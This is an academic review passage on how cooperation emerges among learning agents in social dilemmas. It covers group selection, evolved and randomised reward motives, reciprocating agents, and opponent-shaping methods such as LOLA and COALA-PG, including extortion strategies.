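
### The group selection argument

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, a player who cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains 3. Suppose a mutation makes some agents care enough about their partners to cooperate. If agents meet at random, these altruists receive as much help as selfish agents do but earn 1 less, so the motive dies out however much it benefits their partners.

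Altruists can do better than selfish agents only if they receive more help. Let r be an altruist's chance of meeting an altruist minus a selfish agent's chance of meeting one. Altruists gain 3r from meeting other altruists more often and lose 1 by cooperating, so the motive spreads when r > 1/3. In general, it spreads when r > c/b, where c is what the cooperator loses and b is what its partner gains.

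According to the theory of group selection, differences between groups can provide this advantage. For example, two large groups of equal size might have 80% and 20% altruists, with members playing only within their own group.

| | Altruists earn | Selfish agents earn |
|---|---|---|
| Group with 80% altruists | 2.40 | 3.40 |
| Group with 20% altruists | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Average over both groups | 2.04 | 1.96 |

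Selfish agents earn 1 more in each group, but altruists earn more overall because most of them are in the better group. Here r is 0.36, just above the threshold. The advantage disappears if the groups stay separate, because the share of selfish agents grows in both. Altruism lasts only if something keeps making the groups unequal, and biologists have long disputed how often that happens in nature.

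### Evolving a reward in Cleanup and Harvest

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used selection to shape the intrinsic reward of agents in five-player Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent had a reward network, a small neural network with two hidden units, that took in the smoothed recent rewards of all five players and added its output to the agent's own reward. Depending on its weights, such a network can represent something like envy, guilt or pleasure in other players' success. The weights and settings such as the learning rate evolved in a population of 50 agents. Agents also inherited learned policies, so they did not start from scratch each generation.

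The researchers compared three schemes:

- **Random matching.** Each agent had its own reward network, and its fitness was its own average return. Groups formed at random.
- **Assortative matching.** Fitness was the same, but agents played with others that had recently been about as cooperative. In Cleanup, this meant the number of steps spent cleaning. In Harvest, it meant how far an agent's return fell below the group's average.
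- **Shared reward network.** Reward networks formed a separate population. In each episode, five randomly chosen agents all used the same one. Its fitness was the group's total return, while policies still competed on individual return.

| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Total return near 0 | Total return near 400 |
| Random | Individual | No better | Moderately better |
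| Assortative | None | No better | No better |
| Assortative | Individual | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared | As high as with assortative matching | As high as with assortative matching |

In Harvest, a group earns a return of 400 if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Shared networks did about as well as the hand-written inequity aversion described in the previous section. The assortative results are especially informative because neither being grouped with cooperators nor having an individually evolved reward achieved much alone.

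Selection also produced different motives in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two weights in the network's final layer ended up near zero, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a simple liking for other players' rewards. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, which suggests a more complicated preference.

The success of shared networks is weaker evidence for group selection than it appears. In the usual theory, altruists have to survive alongside selfish members of their own group, who earn more. Here all five players in a game always had the same reward network, so a player with a selfish network could never exploit one with an altruistic network. The fitness rule also selected directly for high group returns. Wang and colleagues made both changes at once and did not test individual networks scored on the group's return, so the experiment can't separate the two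 effects. They acknowledge that their scheme departs from standard theory because policies keep switching reward networks. They suggest that a shared network may resemble a cultural norm that spreads when the groups holding it prosper.

The experimenters therefore didn't choose the motive, but they chose who would share it and whose success would count. They also gave every agent perfect knowledge of the others' rewards, which a reward network of this kind needs as input.

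### Relatives and visible motives

Relatives tend to share genes, so they can meet the condition for altruism without anyone pairing them up. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each agent a string of genes and added h times its partner's payoff to its own, where h is the fraction of genes the two share. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, it increases the agent's reward when h > c/b. This matches the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule for altruism towards relatives. In a population of 64 Q-learners, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes, agents learned to cooperate with partners above the threshold and defect against the rest. When agents were rewarded only with their own payoffs, they all defected.

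The genes in this experiment did not evolve, and the researchers took the reward from theory, so the agreement with Hamilton's rule follows from how they defined the reward. The measure they used also overstates kinship. In biology, relatedness is how much more likely than average two individuals are to share a gene, but two random strings in this population already have half their genes in common. With c/b at 1/3, an agent would cooperate with a typical stranger, which selection would not favour.

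Altruism can also spread among strangers if they can see how altruistic their partners are. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) simulated 10,000 players that don't learn. Each inherits a degree of concern δ, which is the weight it puts on its partner's payoff, and puts the remaining weight on its own. Partners know each other's δ and play an equilibrium of the game with these weighted payoffs, but their reproduction depends only on the unweighted payoffs they earn.

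A player with δ above (T − R)/(T − S) wants to cooperate with a cooperator, and one with δ above (P − S)/(T − S) wants to cooperate even with a defector. If greed is smaller than fear, players with δ between the two thresholds are conditional cooperators. With R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 3.5, this range runs from about 0.14 to 0.29. Because these players cooperate with altruists and defect against selfish players, their concern for others can gain them enough payoff to make up for what they give up.

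Populations that started out entirely selfish evolved cooperation under these conditions, but it rose and fell in cycles. Conditional cooperators replaced defectors, but they sometimes failed to cooperate with one another and so lost ground to unconditional altruists. Defectors then returned to exploit the altruists. At T = 4, the value in this report's standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the two thresholds coincide at 1/4 and there are no conditional cooperators. Above T = 4, defectors take over.

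Individual selection can favour altruism in Salahshour and Couzin's model, but only if players have accurate information about one another's motives and the dilemma involves more fear than greed. The first condition was missing when random matching failed in Cleanup. Wang and colleagues' agents could not see one another's reward networks, so no agent could be treated better because others saw that its network was altruistic.

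### Rewards learned from a score

When motives are selected using a designer's score, the designer chooses the score instead of the motive. Two studies from 2026 show this especially clearly, although neither uses natural selection.

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, inferred a reward function from examples of better and worse behaviour. They recorded 500 episodes in which two agents moved at random around a tree with 16 apples. Halfway through each episode, the researchers removed some of the apples. They then ranked the episodes by a resilience score, based on how well consumption, the apple supply, equality and access to food held up after the disruption. Finally, they used an algorithm to search for a reward function that gave higher-ranked episodes a higher total reward.

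Agents trained on this reward plus their own apples took the last apple in 13.2% of test episodes, far less often than agents trained on apples alone. On a larger map with four agents, they took it in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50. The researchers wrote no rule about the last apple, but they did write the resilience score and pick by hand the features that the best reward function used, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest one. They also chose that function from 27 configurations partly because its agents seldom took the last apple, so the low rate is not an independent test of the method.

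In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), the outer process was an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6. It repeatedly edited the prompts, feedback and software tools that a second language model used to write programs to play Cleanup, and kept edits that raised a fixed score. Every run added an explicit fairness rule, usually a rota for cleaning, when the score was the return of the worst-off player, but none did when it was the total return. With one of the two program-writing models, using the worst-off player's return as the score raised equality from 0.55 to 0.98 and reduced total return by only 1%.

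One program controlled all ten players, so none could pursue its own interest, and Gallego describes the result as joint optimisation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cooperation among selfish agents. But it isolates the designer's influence unusually well, because the researcher agent and the game stayed the same and an explicit fairness rule appeared only when the objective required one.

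### When growth is the only score

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studied what happens to a generous motive when agents that invest more in their own growth multiply faster. Language models ran 100 farms, each guided by a short list of written principles. Farms had to trade with one another to produce beer, then decided how much to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In each of 100 rounds, 40 farms died and new ones took their place. Each new farm inherited the principles of an existing farm, chosen with probability proportional to its investment. The language models also revised the principles every round.

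| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans over the whole run |
|---|---|
| Give at least half | 14% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't share | 22% |
| Also refuse farms that aren't selective about partners | 27% |
| Relax giving and trade rules when others share less | 33% |

Enforcement slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the last twenty rounds, farms that started with any of the first three sets of principles gave only about 6%. Chassang's mathematical model helps explain why strict enforcement fails. A population of strict enforcers can repel a few selfish farms, but once the enforcers become a minority, they lose output both by giving it away and by refusing trades. If they give away half their output and mutations are rare, a population of ten farms consists entirely of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time. If enforcers instead stop giving and trade freely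 while they are in a minority, the population can, under suitable conditions, consist entirely of them at least half the time.

Group selection also works against giving beer to humans, because the gifts slow a group's growth even if every member gives. Chassang contrasts the farms with a 2003 argument by Robert Boyd and colleagues that costly punishment can survive because it makes a group more successful. Cleaning the river in Cleanup likewise makes the whole group richer.

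### Random motives, partly hidden

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, randomized the agents' motives instead of selecting them. In each training episode, the algorithm divided the agents into random groups and gave each agent a randomly weighted average of its own and its group members' rewards. Agents saw these weights with random noise, which was greater for some agents than for others. An agent that can't tell whether its partner is rewarded for helping it has to judge by what the partner does. In the tests, all agents were selfish and could see this without noise, so any cooperation had to come from what they had learned in training.

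The first environment was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent could give up 2 units of reward to give its partner 4, with a 90% chance of another round. The grim trigger needs only a 50% chance to sustain cooperation, yet agents trained only on selfish reward learned to defect. Agents trained with random preferences cooperated with copies of themselves. To check that they weren't simply cooperating with everyone, Baker paired them with a program that always cooperated and one that always defected. They defected more often against the program that always defected.

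In further runs that varied the training, agents learned to defect if both received the same noisy information. Agents with separate but equally noisy information cooperated, but often did so even with an agent that always defected. Reciprocity was strongest when the amount of noise also differed between agents. It was much more stable when agents sometimes trained against earlier versions of themselves.

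Baker then tested for reputation in groups of three, where two agents played each round while the third watched. In one test, an agent watched a fixed program play others and first played it in the final round. The agent usually defected against a program that had defected and cooperated with one that had cooperated. Agents trained on selfish reward, or without noise, never learned to do this. A harder test required an agent to remember a cooperative partner after that partner had played against a defector. Agents treated the cooperator and the defector differently, but far from reliably.

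Two other environments tested whether agents could form teams:

- **Prisoner's Buddy.** Five agents each choose a partner or sit out. Two that choose each other earn 2 each, while an agent whose choice goes unreturned loses 2 and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish agents formed no teams. Agents trained with random preferences formed pairs that often lasted for most of the episode.
- **Oasis.** Three simulated bodies compete for food that can keep only two of them alive. With enough noise in training, up to 90% of deaths in an episode fell on one agent, which suggests that the other two had joined forces to keep it away from the food. Fixed teams still did better, and training took millions of episodes.

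Oasis also shows that cooperation within a team can be very bad for those outside it.

The designer gives some agents a motive to cooperate during training, which is easy to overlook because no agent has an added motive during the tests. With two agents, the sampling rules leave both selfish in half of all training episodes. In the other half, an agent puts more than a third of the weight on its partner's payoff three times out of four, which is enough to make cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does. About three in eight training partners therefore have a built-in reason to cooperate unconditionally, and the agents learn when to return that cooperation.

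Random preferences also raised collective return in Cleanup and Harvest to levels comparable with earlier methods. The noise made no important difference in these games, although it had been crucial for reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Baker reported only collective return for the two games, so the agents may have learned to help one another regardless of what the others did.

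## Agents that reciprocate, and agents that anticipate how others learn

Tit-for-tat can't be applied directly to the Coin Game, because no single step is an act of cooperation or defection that an agent could copy. Lerer and Peysakhovich built a version of the strategy for games like this because they had found that ordinary learning didn't reliably produce cooperation even in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They had trained policy-gradient agents with one round of memory under favourable conditions, where each game started as if both agents had just cooperated and had only a 5% chance of ending after each round. The agents still cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperating the better choice in a single round, which meant there was no longer a dilemma.

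### Tit-for-tat from two networks

Their agent, which they call approximate Markov tit-for-tat, works as follows:

1. Before the game, train one pair of networks on selfish reward and another pair on the sum of both players' rewards. This gives a defecting policy and a cooperating policy.
2. Start the game with the cooperating policy. After each of the partner's moves, check whether the cooperating policy would have made the same move.
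3. If it would not, simulate the game many times from each of the two moves, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is an estimate of what it gained by deviating. Add this to a running total.
4. When the total passes a threshold, switch to the defecting policy for k steps, where k is large enough that the partner loses more than α times what it gained. The designer sets α above 1.
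5. Reset the total to zero and cooperate again.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the partner gains 1 by deviating and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. Ignoring discounting, one round of punishment is therefore enough for any α below 2. Cooperation can resume after the punishment even if the partner defected during it, so the strategy is closer to win-stay, lose-shift than to tit-for-tat.

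Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever this agent is cooperating. The proof requires that, in every state, a permanent change from mutual cooperation to mutual defection would lower the partner's return by more than d/γ, where d is the most the partner can gain from a single deviation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this means 2/(1 − γ) > 1/γ, or γ > 1/3, the same threshold as for the grim trigger. The proof also assumes that the agent's policies and value estimates are exact, that there is no conflict over which way to cooperate, and that the defecting policy is the partner's best reply during a punishment. It does not show that a learning partner will discover that cooperating is best.

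The researchers tested the agent in the Coin Game, with 1,000 games for each pairing. The table gives the average score of the agent listed in the left column.

| Agent | Against its own kind | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | 68 | −56 |
| Always defects | 2 | 109 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 109 | 2 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | 69 | −14 |

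A partner of the reciprocating agent scored higher by cooperating (65) than by defecting (32). The grim trigger in this test switched permanently to defection as soon as its partner made a move that its own cooperating network would not have made. Two cooperating networks rarely choose exactly the same steps, so it ended up behaving like a defector even towards cooperators. The reciprocating agent avoids this mistake because it judges a move by how much the partner gained from it, and a harmless detour gains the partner nothing. It also did well in a version of the video game Pong in which agents learn directly from the screen, and a player who scores a point gains 1 while the other player loses 2.

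In another Coin Game test, one agent kept a fixed strategy while a new selfish agent learned to play against it. Against an agent that always cooperated or always defected, the learner took every coin it could. Against the reciprocating agent, it learned to cooperate, and both earned more. The researchers could not repeat this in Pong because their training algorithm became unstable at the level of patience needed.

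The learner came to cooperate entirely through selfish reward, but Lerer and Peysakhovich largely designed the teacher's cooperation. They trained the teacher to maximise the joint reward, wrote its rule for when to punish and forgive, and gave it a simulator of the game that included its partner's rewards.

### Judging by results

An agent can't evaluate a partner's moves if it doesn't see them. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes an agent that looks only at its own reward. The main test was Fishery, a game in which two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on one side, then swim to the other and mature. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature fish 3, so an agent that leaves a young fish alone gives up 1 and offers its partner 3, as in the donation game.

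The agent again has a cooperating and a defecting policy from training. It cooperates as long as its average reward so far is above the threshold

T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD,

where ρ_CC is its average reward when both cooperate, ρ_CD is its average reward when it cooperates and its partner defects, and α between 0 and 1 now sets how lenient it is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so with α = 0.1 the agent cooperates while it averages more than 2.7.

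Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees for games in which average rewards don't depend on the starting state. If the partner cooperates, both players earn the full reward of mutual cooperation. If the partner's behavior keeps the agent below its threshold, the partner earns no more than it would under mutual defection. A partner that has defected can restore cooperation sooner by letting the agent earn extra, which the researchers call "giving flowers to apologize".

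Real games are short and involve luck, so in practice the agent uses a threshold that comes from simulated games and changes over time. This threshold allows for the bad luck that two cooperators sometimes have. In Fishery, agents with this rule kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

An agent that judges others by results is vulnerable when harm is rare but severe. In one version of Pong, the player who concedes a point loses 2/p with probability p instead of always losing 2. The average loss is the same, but with p = 0.1 the player loses 20 about one time in ten and otherwise loses nothing. A defector can then score several times before the agent has any evidence of defection. In short games, defectors exploited the outcome-based agent but not the earlier agent, which calculates the expected harm of each move. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude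 that a good agent should consider intentions as well as consequences.

### Matching a co-player's niceness

Both of these agents switch between two fixed policies, and both are for two-player games. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, wanted reciprocity that could vary by degree and work in larger groups. They trained two kinds of agents together. An innovator receives only the reward from the game. An imitator receives an additional intrinsic reward,

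−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²,

where N measures how nice each has recently been. The penalty is zero when the two are equally nice and grows as they diverge in either direction.

The imitator learns to judge how nice an action is. One part of its network estimates the imitator's future reward from the innovator's current situation, and another estimates it from that situation and the innovator's chosen action. The niceness of the action is the second estimate minus the first, so it is positive if the action improves the imitator's prospects. N is the sum of these differences, with older ones discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, so an action counts half as much after about 14 steps. The imitator then applies the same network to its own actions, which makes sense only in symmetric games, where an action that helps one player would also help the other if they swapped places.

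In the Coin Game, the network gave an average niceness of −0.35 to taking a coin of the imitator's colour and almost exactly 0 to everything else, as a designer would have done by hand. Pairs of one innovator and one imitator cooperated more than selfish pairs, but much less than approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which achieved near-perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think that tit-for-tat gives a learner a clearer signal because it switches between two distinct policies.

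One innovator and four imitators also played Cleanup and Harvest together. In Cleanup, the innovator periodically went to clean the river and several imitators joined it. The group earned far more than selfish agents did. In Harvest, the group first depleted the apples like a selfish group, then recovered as the imitators learned which apples were harmful to take. A second type of imitator, which used a hand-written measure of niceness, recovered sooner and did better.

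Two further experiments in Cleanup support the claim that reciprocity caused the improvement. In the first, imitators copied the innovator's general policy but had no reward for matching its niceness. They did no better than selfish agents, because copying over many episodes gives the innovator no feedback within an episode. In the second, Eccles and colleagues made several copies of an innovator that had learned to clean and let them continue learning together without imitators. Cleaning and collective return fell quickly, because the innovator had learned to cooperate only as a way to increase its own reward among imitators. The imitators' reward for reciprocating was built in, and the researchers tuned its strength for each game.

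### Seeing the game from the other side

Training a cooperating policy on joint reward requires access to the partner's reward. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, avoid this by having the agent imagine itself in its partner's position, an idea they take from psychological research on perspective taking. The agent learns a value Q for each combination of its own action and its partner's. A separate model predicts the partner's response to each action the agent might take. The agent then evaluates

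Q(own action, partner's action) + α Q(predicted response, own action).

The second term uses the agent's own values with the roles reversed to estimate what the partner will get. Adding the term produces a cooperating policy, and subtracting it produces a defecting one. The agent cooperates until it has lost more than a set amount because of its partner's actions, defects for a fixed number of steps, and then cooperates again.

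In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 4. If it expects defection, cooperating is worth 4α and defecting is worth 1 + α. Cooperating is better in both cases when α exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as for an agent that receives a share of its partner's reward. Morri and colleagues correctly describe their method as leaving rewards unmodified, but the cooperating policy removes the dilemma just as an added concern for the partner would. The practical advantage is that the agent doesn't have to observe anyone else's reward.

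A selfish partner can exploit the cooperating policy when it is used without the switching rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperating policy averaged 0.7 per round against the policy-gradient algorithm PPO, while PPO averaged 3.7. Adding the switching rule changed what PPO learned. The table gives the two players' combined reward in three repeated games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, both receive the lower number, and the player who named it also takes 2 from the other player.

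| Game | Highest possible | Two PPO agents | PPO and a pre-trained switching agent | PPO and a switching agent that is still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The last column shows that the teacher doesn't need to finish learning before the pupil starts. But the method had less effect in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can briefly freeze each other. Two PPO agents earned 14 in total, PPO with an agent that always cooperated earned 18, and PPO with a switching agent earned 16, but the error bars overlapped. The switching agent tried to freeze its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 when cooperating agents played each other. Punishment seems to help less when the players' main difficulty is dividing up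 the work.

### Anticipating a partner's next lesson

In all these methods, the designer decides that the agent should reciprocate. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) objected in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* that Lerer and Peysakhovich's method codes reciprocity into the algorithm instead of letting it emerge from learning. They proposed changing how a selfish agent learns. Their method, LOLA, is the best-known way of making an agent learning-aware.

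An ordinary learner asks how a small change to its policy would affect its payoff if its partner stayed the same. A LOLA agent calculates how the change would affect its payoff after the partner's next learning step. Suppose each player's policy has one parameter, θ₁ for the agent and θ₂ for the partner, and V₁ and V₂ are their expected returns. If the partner is an ordinary learner with step size η, it will change θ₂ by

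Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

For a small step, the agent's return afterwards is approximately

V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The agent differentiates this with respect to its own parameter. The direction in which it then moves θ₁ is

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the gradient an ordinary learner would follow. The second multiplies how much the partner's behaviour affects the agent by how much the agent's behaviour changes what the partner learns. The product rule also produces a third term, η (∂V₂/∂θ₂)(∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂), which Foerster and colleagues dropped to concentrate on shaping the partner. For networks with many parameters, the derivatives become vectors and matrices, but the reasoning is the same.

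Anticipating the partner's learning step changes nothing in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent's payoff is 1 − p + 3q and the partner's is 1 − q + 3p. The partner's slope with respect to q is −1 whatever p is, so the partner will always lower q by η. The agent's payoff after that step is 1 − p + 3(q − η), and its slope with respect to p is still −1. In the formula, ∂²V₂/∂p∂q is 0, so the extra term vanishes. With a temptation payoff of 5 instead of 4, the partner's slope becomes −1 − p. Anticipation then discourages cooperation further, because the partner learns to defect faster when the agent cooperates more.

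Memory makes the difference, because an agent that remembers can make its cooperation depend on its partner's. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability x after its partner cooperated and y after it defected, while the partner cooperates with probability q in every round. Over a long game, the agent cooperates in a share y + (x − y)q of the rounds. The partner's average payoff is then

1 − q + 3[y + (x − y)q],

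and its slope with respect to q is 3(x − y) − 1. The partner therefore learns to cooperate if x − y is greater than 1/3, and to defect if it is smaller. The agent now has a say in what its partner learns.

An ordinary learner would lower both x and y, since cooperating less saves it the cost whatever its partner just did. Its slopes are −q for x and −(1 − q) for y. LOLA adds 3η(3 − x + y) to the slope for x and subtracts the same amount from the slope for y. If x and y are equal and q is one half, x rises whenever η is above 1/18, while y falls faster than before. The agent moves towards tit-for-tat, rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, although nothing in the algorithm specifies that strategy.

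### What LOLA achieved

Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of LOLA agents with one round of memory in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Each agent had exact derivatives of both players' returns. Over 50 training runs, LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, while ordinary learners averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate the derivatives from sampled games, LOLA agents averaged −1.17.

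A LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner earned −1.28, and its partner earned −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners, which earned −1.99 each in this test. Two LOLA agents did better still, earning −1.04 each. A selfish player would therefore choose LOLA over ordinary learning whichever method its partner used. An agent that also accounted for its LOLA partner's anticipation earned −1.17, less than a LOLA agent earned with the same partner.

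In the Coin Game, pairs of LOLA agents with recurrent networks took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while ordinary learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately. These LOLA agents could read their partner's network parameters, which a real competitor would be unlikely to allow. When they had to estimate those parameters from their partner's behaviour, the figure fell to about 60% and training became less stable.

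Besides needing access to its partner, a LOLA agent assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. Each behaves as if it could steer the other without having to adapt in return, which the paper calls "arrogant" behaviour. LOLA agents can also move away from a pair of policies where ordinary learners would settle. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces this instability to agents that act on the expectation that their partner will comply. A key part of its remedy is the term that Foerster and colleagues had dropped.

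### Shaping without derivatives, and extortion

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), by Christopher Lu and colleagues, treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game, whereas LOLA looks only a step or so ahead and needs to differentiate through the partner's learning rule. In each turn of this longer game, as *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes it, the agent sees both players' current policy parameters, chooses its own for the next batch of ordinary games, and receives the reward it earns in them. The agent can then use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm to learn by trial and error how to steer the partner, without knowing how the partner learns.

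Agents that learn to shape how others learn usually end up exploiting ordinary learners. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent plays tit-for-tat until its partner cooperates consistently, then alternates between outright defection and extortion. Two shaping agents trained against each other reciprocate instead.

Extortion is a technical term from work that William Press and Freeman Dyson published in 2012. An extortionate strategy makes cooperation profitable for the partner but keeps most of the benefit. In the example with x and y, if the agent cooperates half the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects, x − y is 1/2 and the partner's slope is 3 × 1/2 − 1 = 1/2. This is positive, so the partner learns to cooperate in every round, while the agent cooperates in half of them. The agent earns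 3.5 per round, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The partner earns 1.5, only slightly more than the 1 from mutual defection, but it has no better reply.

A learning-aware agent has an incentive to extort a naive partner, so the cooperation between two LOLA agents needs an explanation. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offer one in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. They first trained learning-aware agents against ordinary learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using exact derivatives. The learning-aware agents learned to extort the ordinary learners, even when they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, both became cooperative. An extortioner rewards its partner for cooperating more, so each now had an incentive to cooperate more. At the strategy in the example, each gains 1/2 for every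 unit increase in its own cooperation.

Cooperation emerged only in groups that mixed ordinary learners with learning-aware agents. Groups of learning-aware agents alone remained stuck in mutual defection. Ordinary learners visibly change their behavior in response to how others treat them, which teaches a defector that it can gain by rewarding cooperation. Other learning-aware agents then make pure extortion unprofitable.

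This account also explains why two LOLA agents cooperated when each looked a few learning steps ahead but not when each looked many steps ahead. The simulated partner starts from the real partner's current policy, so after a few steps it still resembles a fellow LOLA agent. After many steps, it has become an ordinary learner that the agent can extort. The two agents then try to extort each other, and both earn little. Meulemans and colleagues checked this by training a new ordinary learner against one of the resulting policies, and the policy did extort it.

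### Learning-aware policy gradients

Meulemans and colleagues also wanted a method that works with large recurrent networks and without access to anyone's parameters. Their agents remember many games in a row with the same partner, so they can see it change from one game to the next. An ordinary partner in these experiments plays B games in parallel and then updates its policy on their average. One action by the agent therefore shifts the update by only about 1/B, but the shift affects the partner's behaviour in all B games that follow. Their method, COALA-PG, credits each action with the later rewards from all B games. Meulemans and colleagues show that this gives the correct gradient on average without a derivative of the partner's update. The learning rule of *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* puts too much weight on the current game, so the effect on the partner gets lost.

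With this correction, COALA-PG agents trained in mixed groups on the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated with one another and extorted ordinary learners, without being told which kind of partner they faced. The same networks trained with the older rule all learned to defect, as did those trained with a version of COALA-PG that ignored the parallel games.

In CleanUp-Lite, learning-aware agents froze each other less often, shared the cleaning more fairly and earned more than agents trained with the older methods. They took advantage of ordinary learners, which did more of the cleaning but still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the other methods. The ordinary learners started with some training, because untrained ones would have learned too slowly for the agent to influence them within its memory.

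COALA-PG has learning-aware agents update slowly and naive agents update quickly, so that the learning-aware agents can observe the naive ones learning. It has no built-in social motive or rule for punishing and forgiving.

### Adapting within a single game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that even this arrangement is unnecessary. They divide earlier methods into two families. LOLA and Advantage Alignment, a 2024 method by Duque and colleagues, explicitly model the partner's learning step, which requires assumptions about how the partner learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* and COALA-PG extend the agent's horizon over many of the partner's updates, which requires a division into fast and slow learners. Weis and colleagues suggest that one agent can be both a fast and a slow learner. Through in-context learning,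 a network with memory can adapt to its partner during a game while its parameters stay fixed, as a language model adapts to examples in its prompt. Between games, training slowly changes the parameters.

To encourage such adaptation, they varied the partners. Each agent played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point, mutual defection 0, exploiting a cooperator 2 and being exploited −1. In half of its games, the partner was another learning agent. In the other half, it was a fixed strategy defined by five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent saw the whole history of the current game but was never told what kind of partner it had.

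Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. One was A2C, a standard method closely related to A3C, with each agent learning independently. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a recurrent network to predict the next action, observation and reward, as a language model predicts the next word. They first trained this network on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. To choose an action, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate the return Q of each action. It then multiplies each action's predicted probability by exp(βQ), which makes actions with higher estimated returns more likely, and retrains the network on the resulting games.

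Agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with each other. Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection instead:

- **No fixed strategies.** Agents that trained only against another learning agent had no variety of partners to adapt to.
- **Known partners.** Agents that were told at the start which fixed strategy they faced, or that their partner was a learning agent, had no need to work it out during the game.

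The second result is more surprising, because extra information about a partner would normally seem to help. Weis and colleagues explain it with a chain of three steps and tested each step separately.

They first trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. Within a single game, it identified the strategy it was facing and settled on the best reply. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which adapted by cooperating, even on unfair terms, when that seemed to be its best reply. The extortioner earned about 0.9 per round with predictive policy improvement and about 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for full cooperation. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Their attempts to extort each other moved both towards cooperation during each game, and training then reinforced this from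 game to game.

The last step was less dependable with A2C agents, which moved towards cooperation at first but in some runs later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute these relapses to unstable training. They also proved that predictive policy improvement has stable points under standard assumptions, but the proof doesn't show that agents cooperate at those points.

In the full experiment, all three steps happen at once. The fixed strategies keep the agents adaptable, adaptable agents can be extorted, and mutual extortion turns into cooperation. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can defect from the first round, which leaves its partner no adaptation to exploit and no reason to offer rewards. Baker's agents likewise learned to reciprocate only when they had to judge a partner by its behaviour.

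The agents that Weis and colleagues trained with A2C have much less built into them than agents in earlier methods. Lerer and Peysakhovich built in a rule for reciprocating, Eccles and colleagues built in a motive to reciprocate, and Foerster and colleagues built in a model of how the partner learns. The A2C agents have only a memory and a standard algorithm that maximises their own reward. Few of the fixed strategies in the pool would train an agent to cooperate, either. If random strategies responded only to their partner's last move, cooperating would be the best reply to about one in eight of them at these payoffs.

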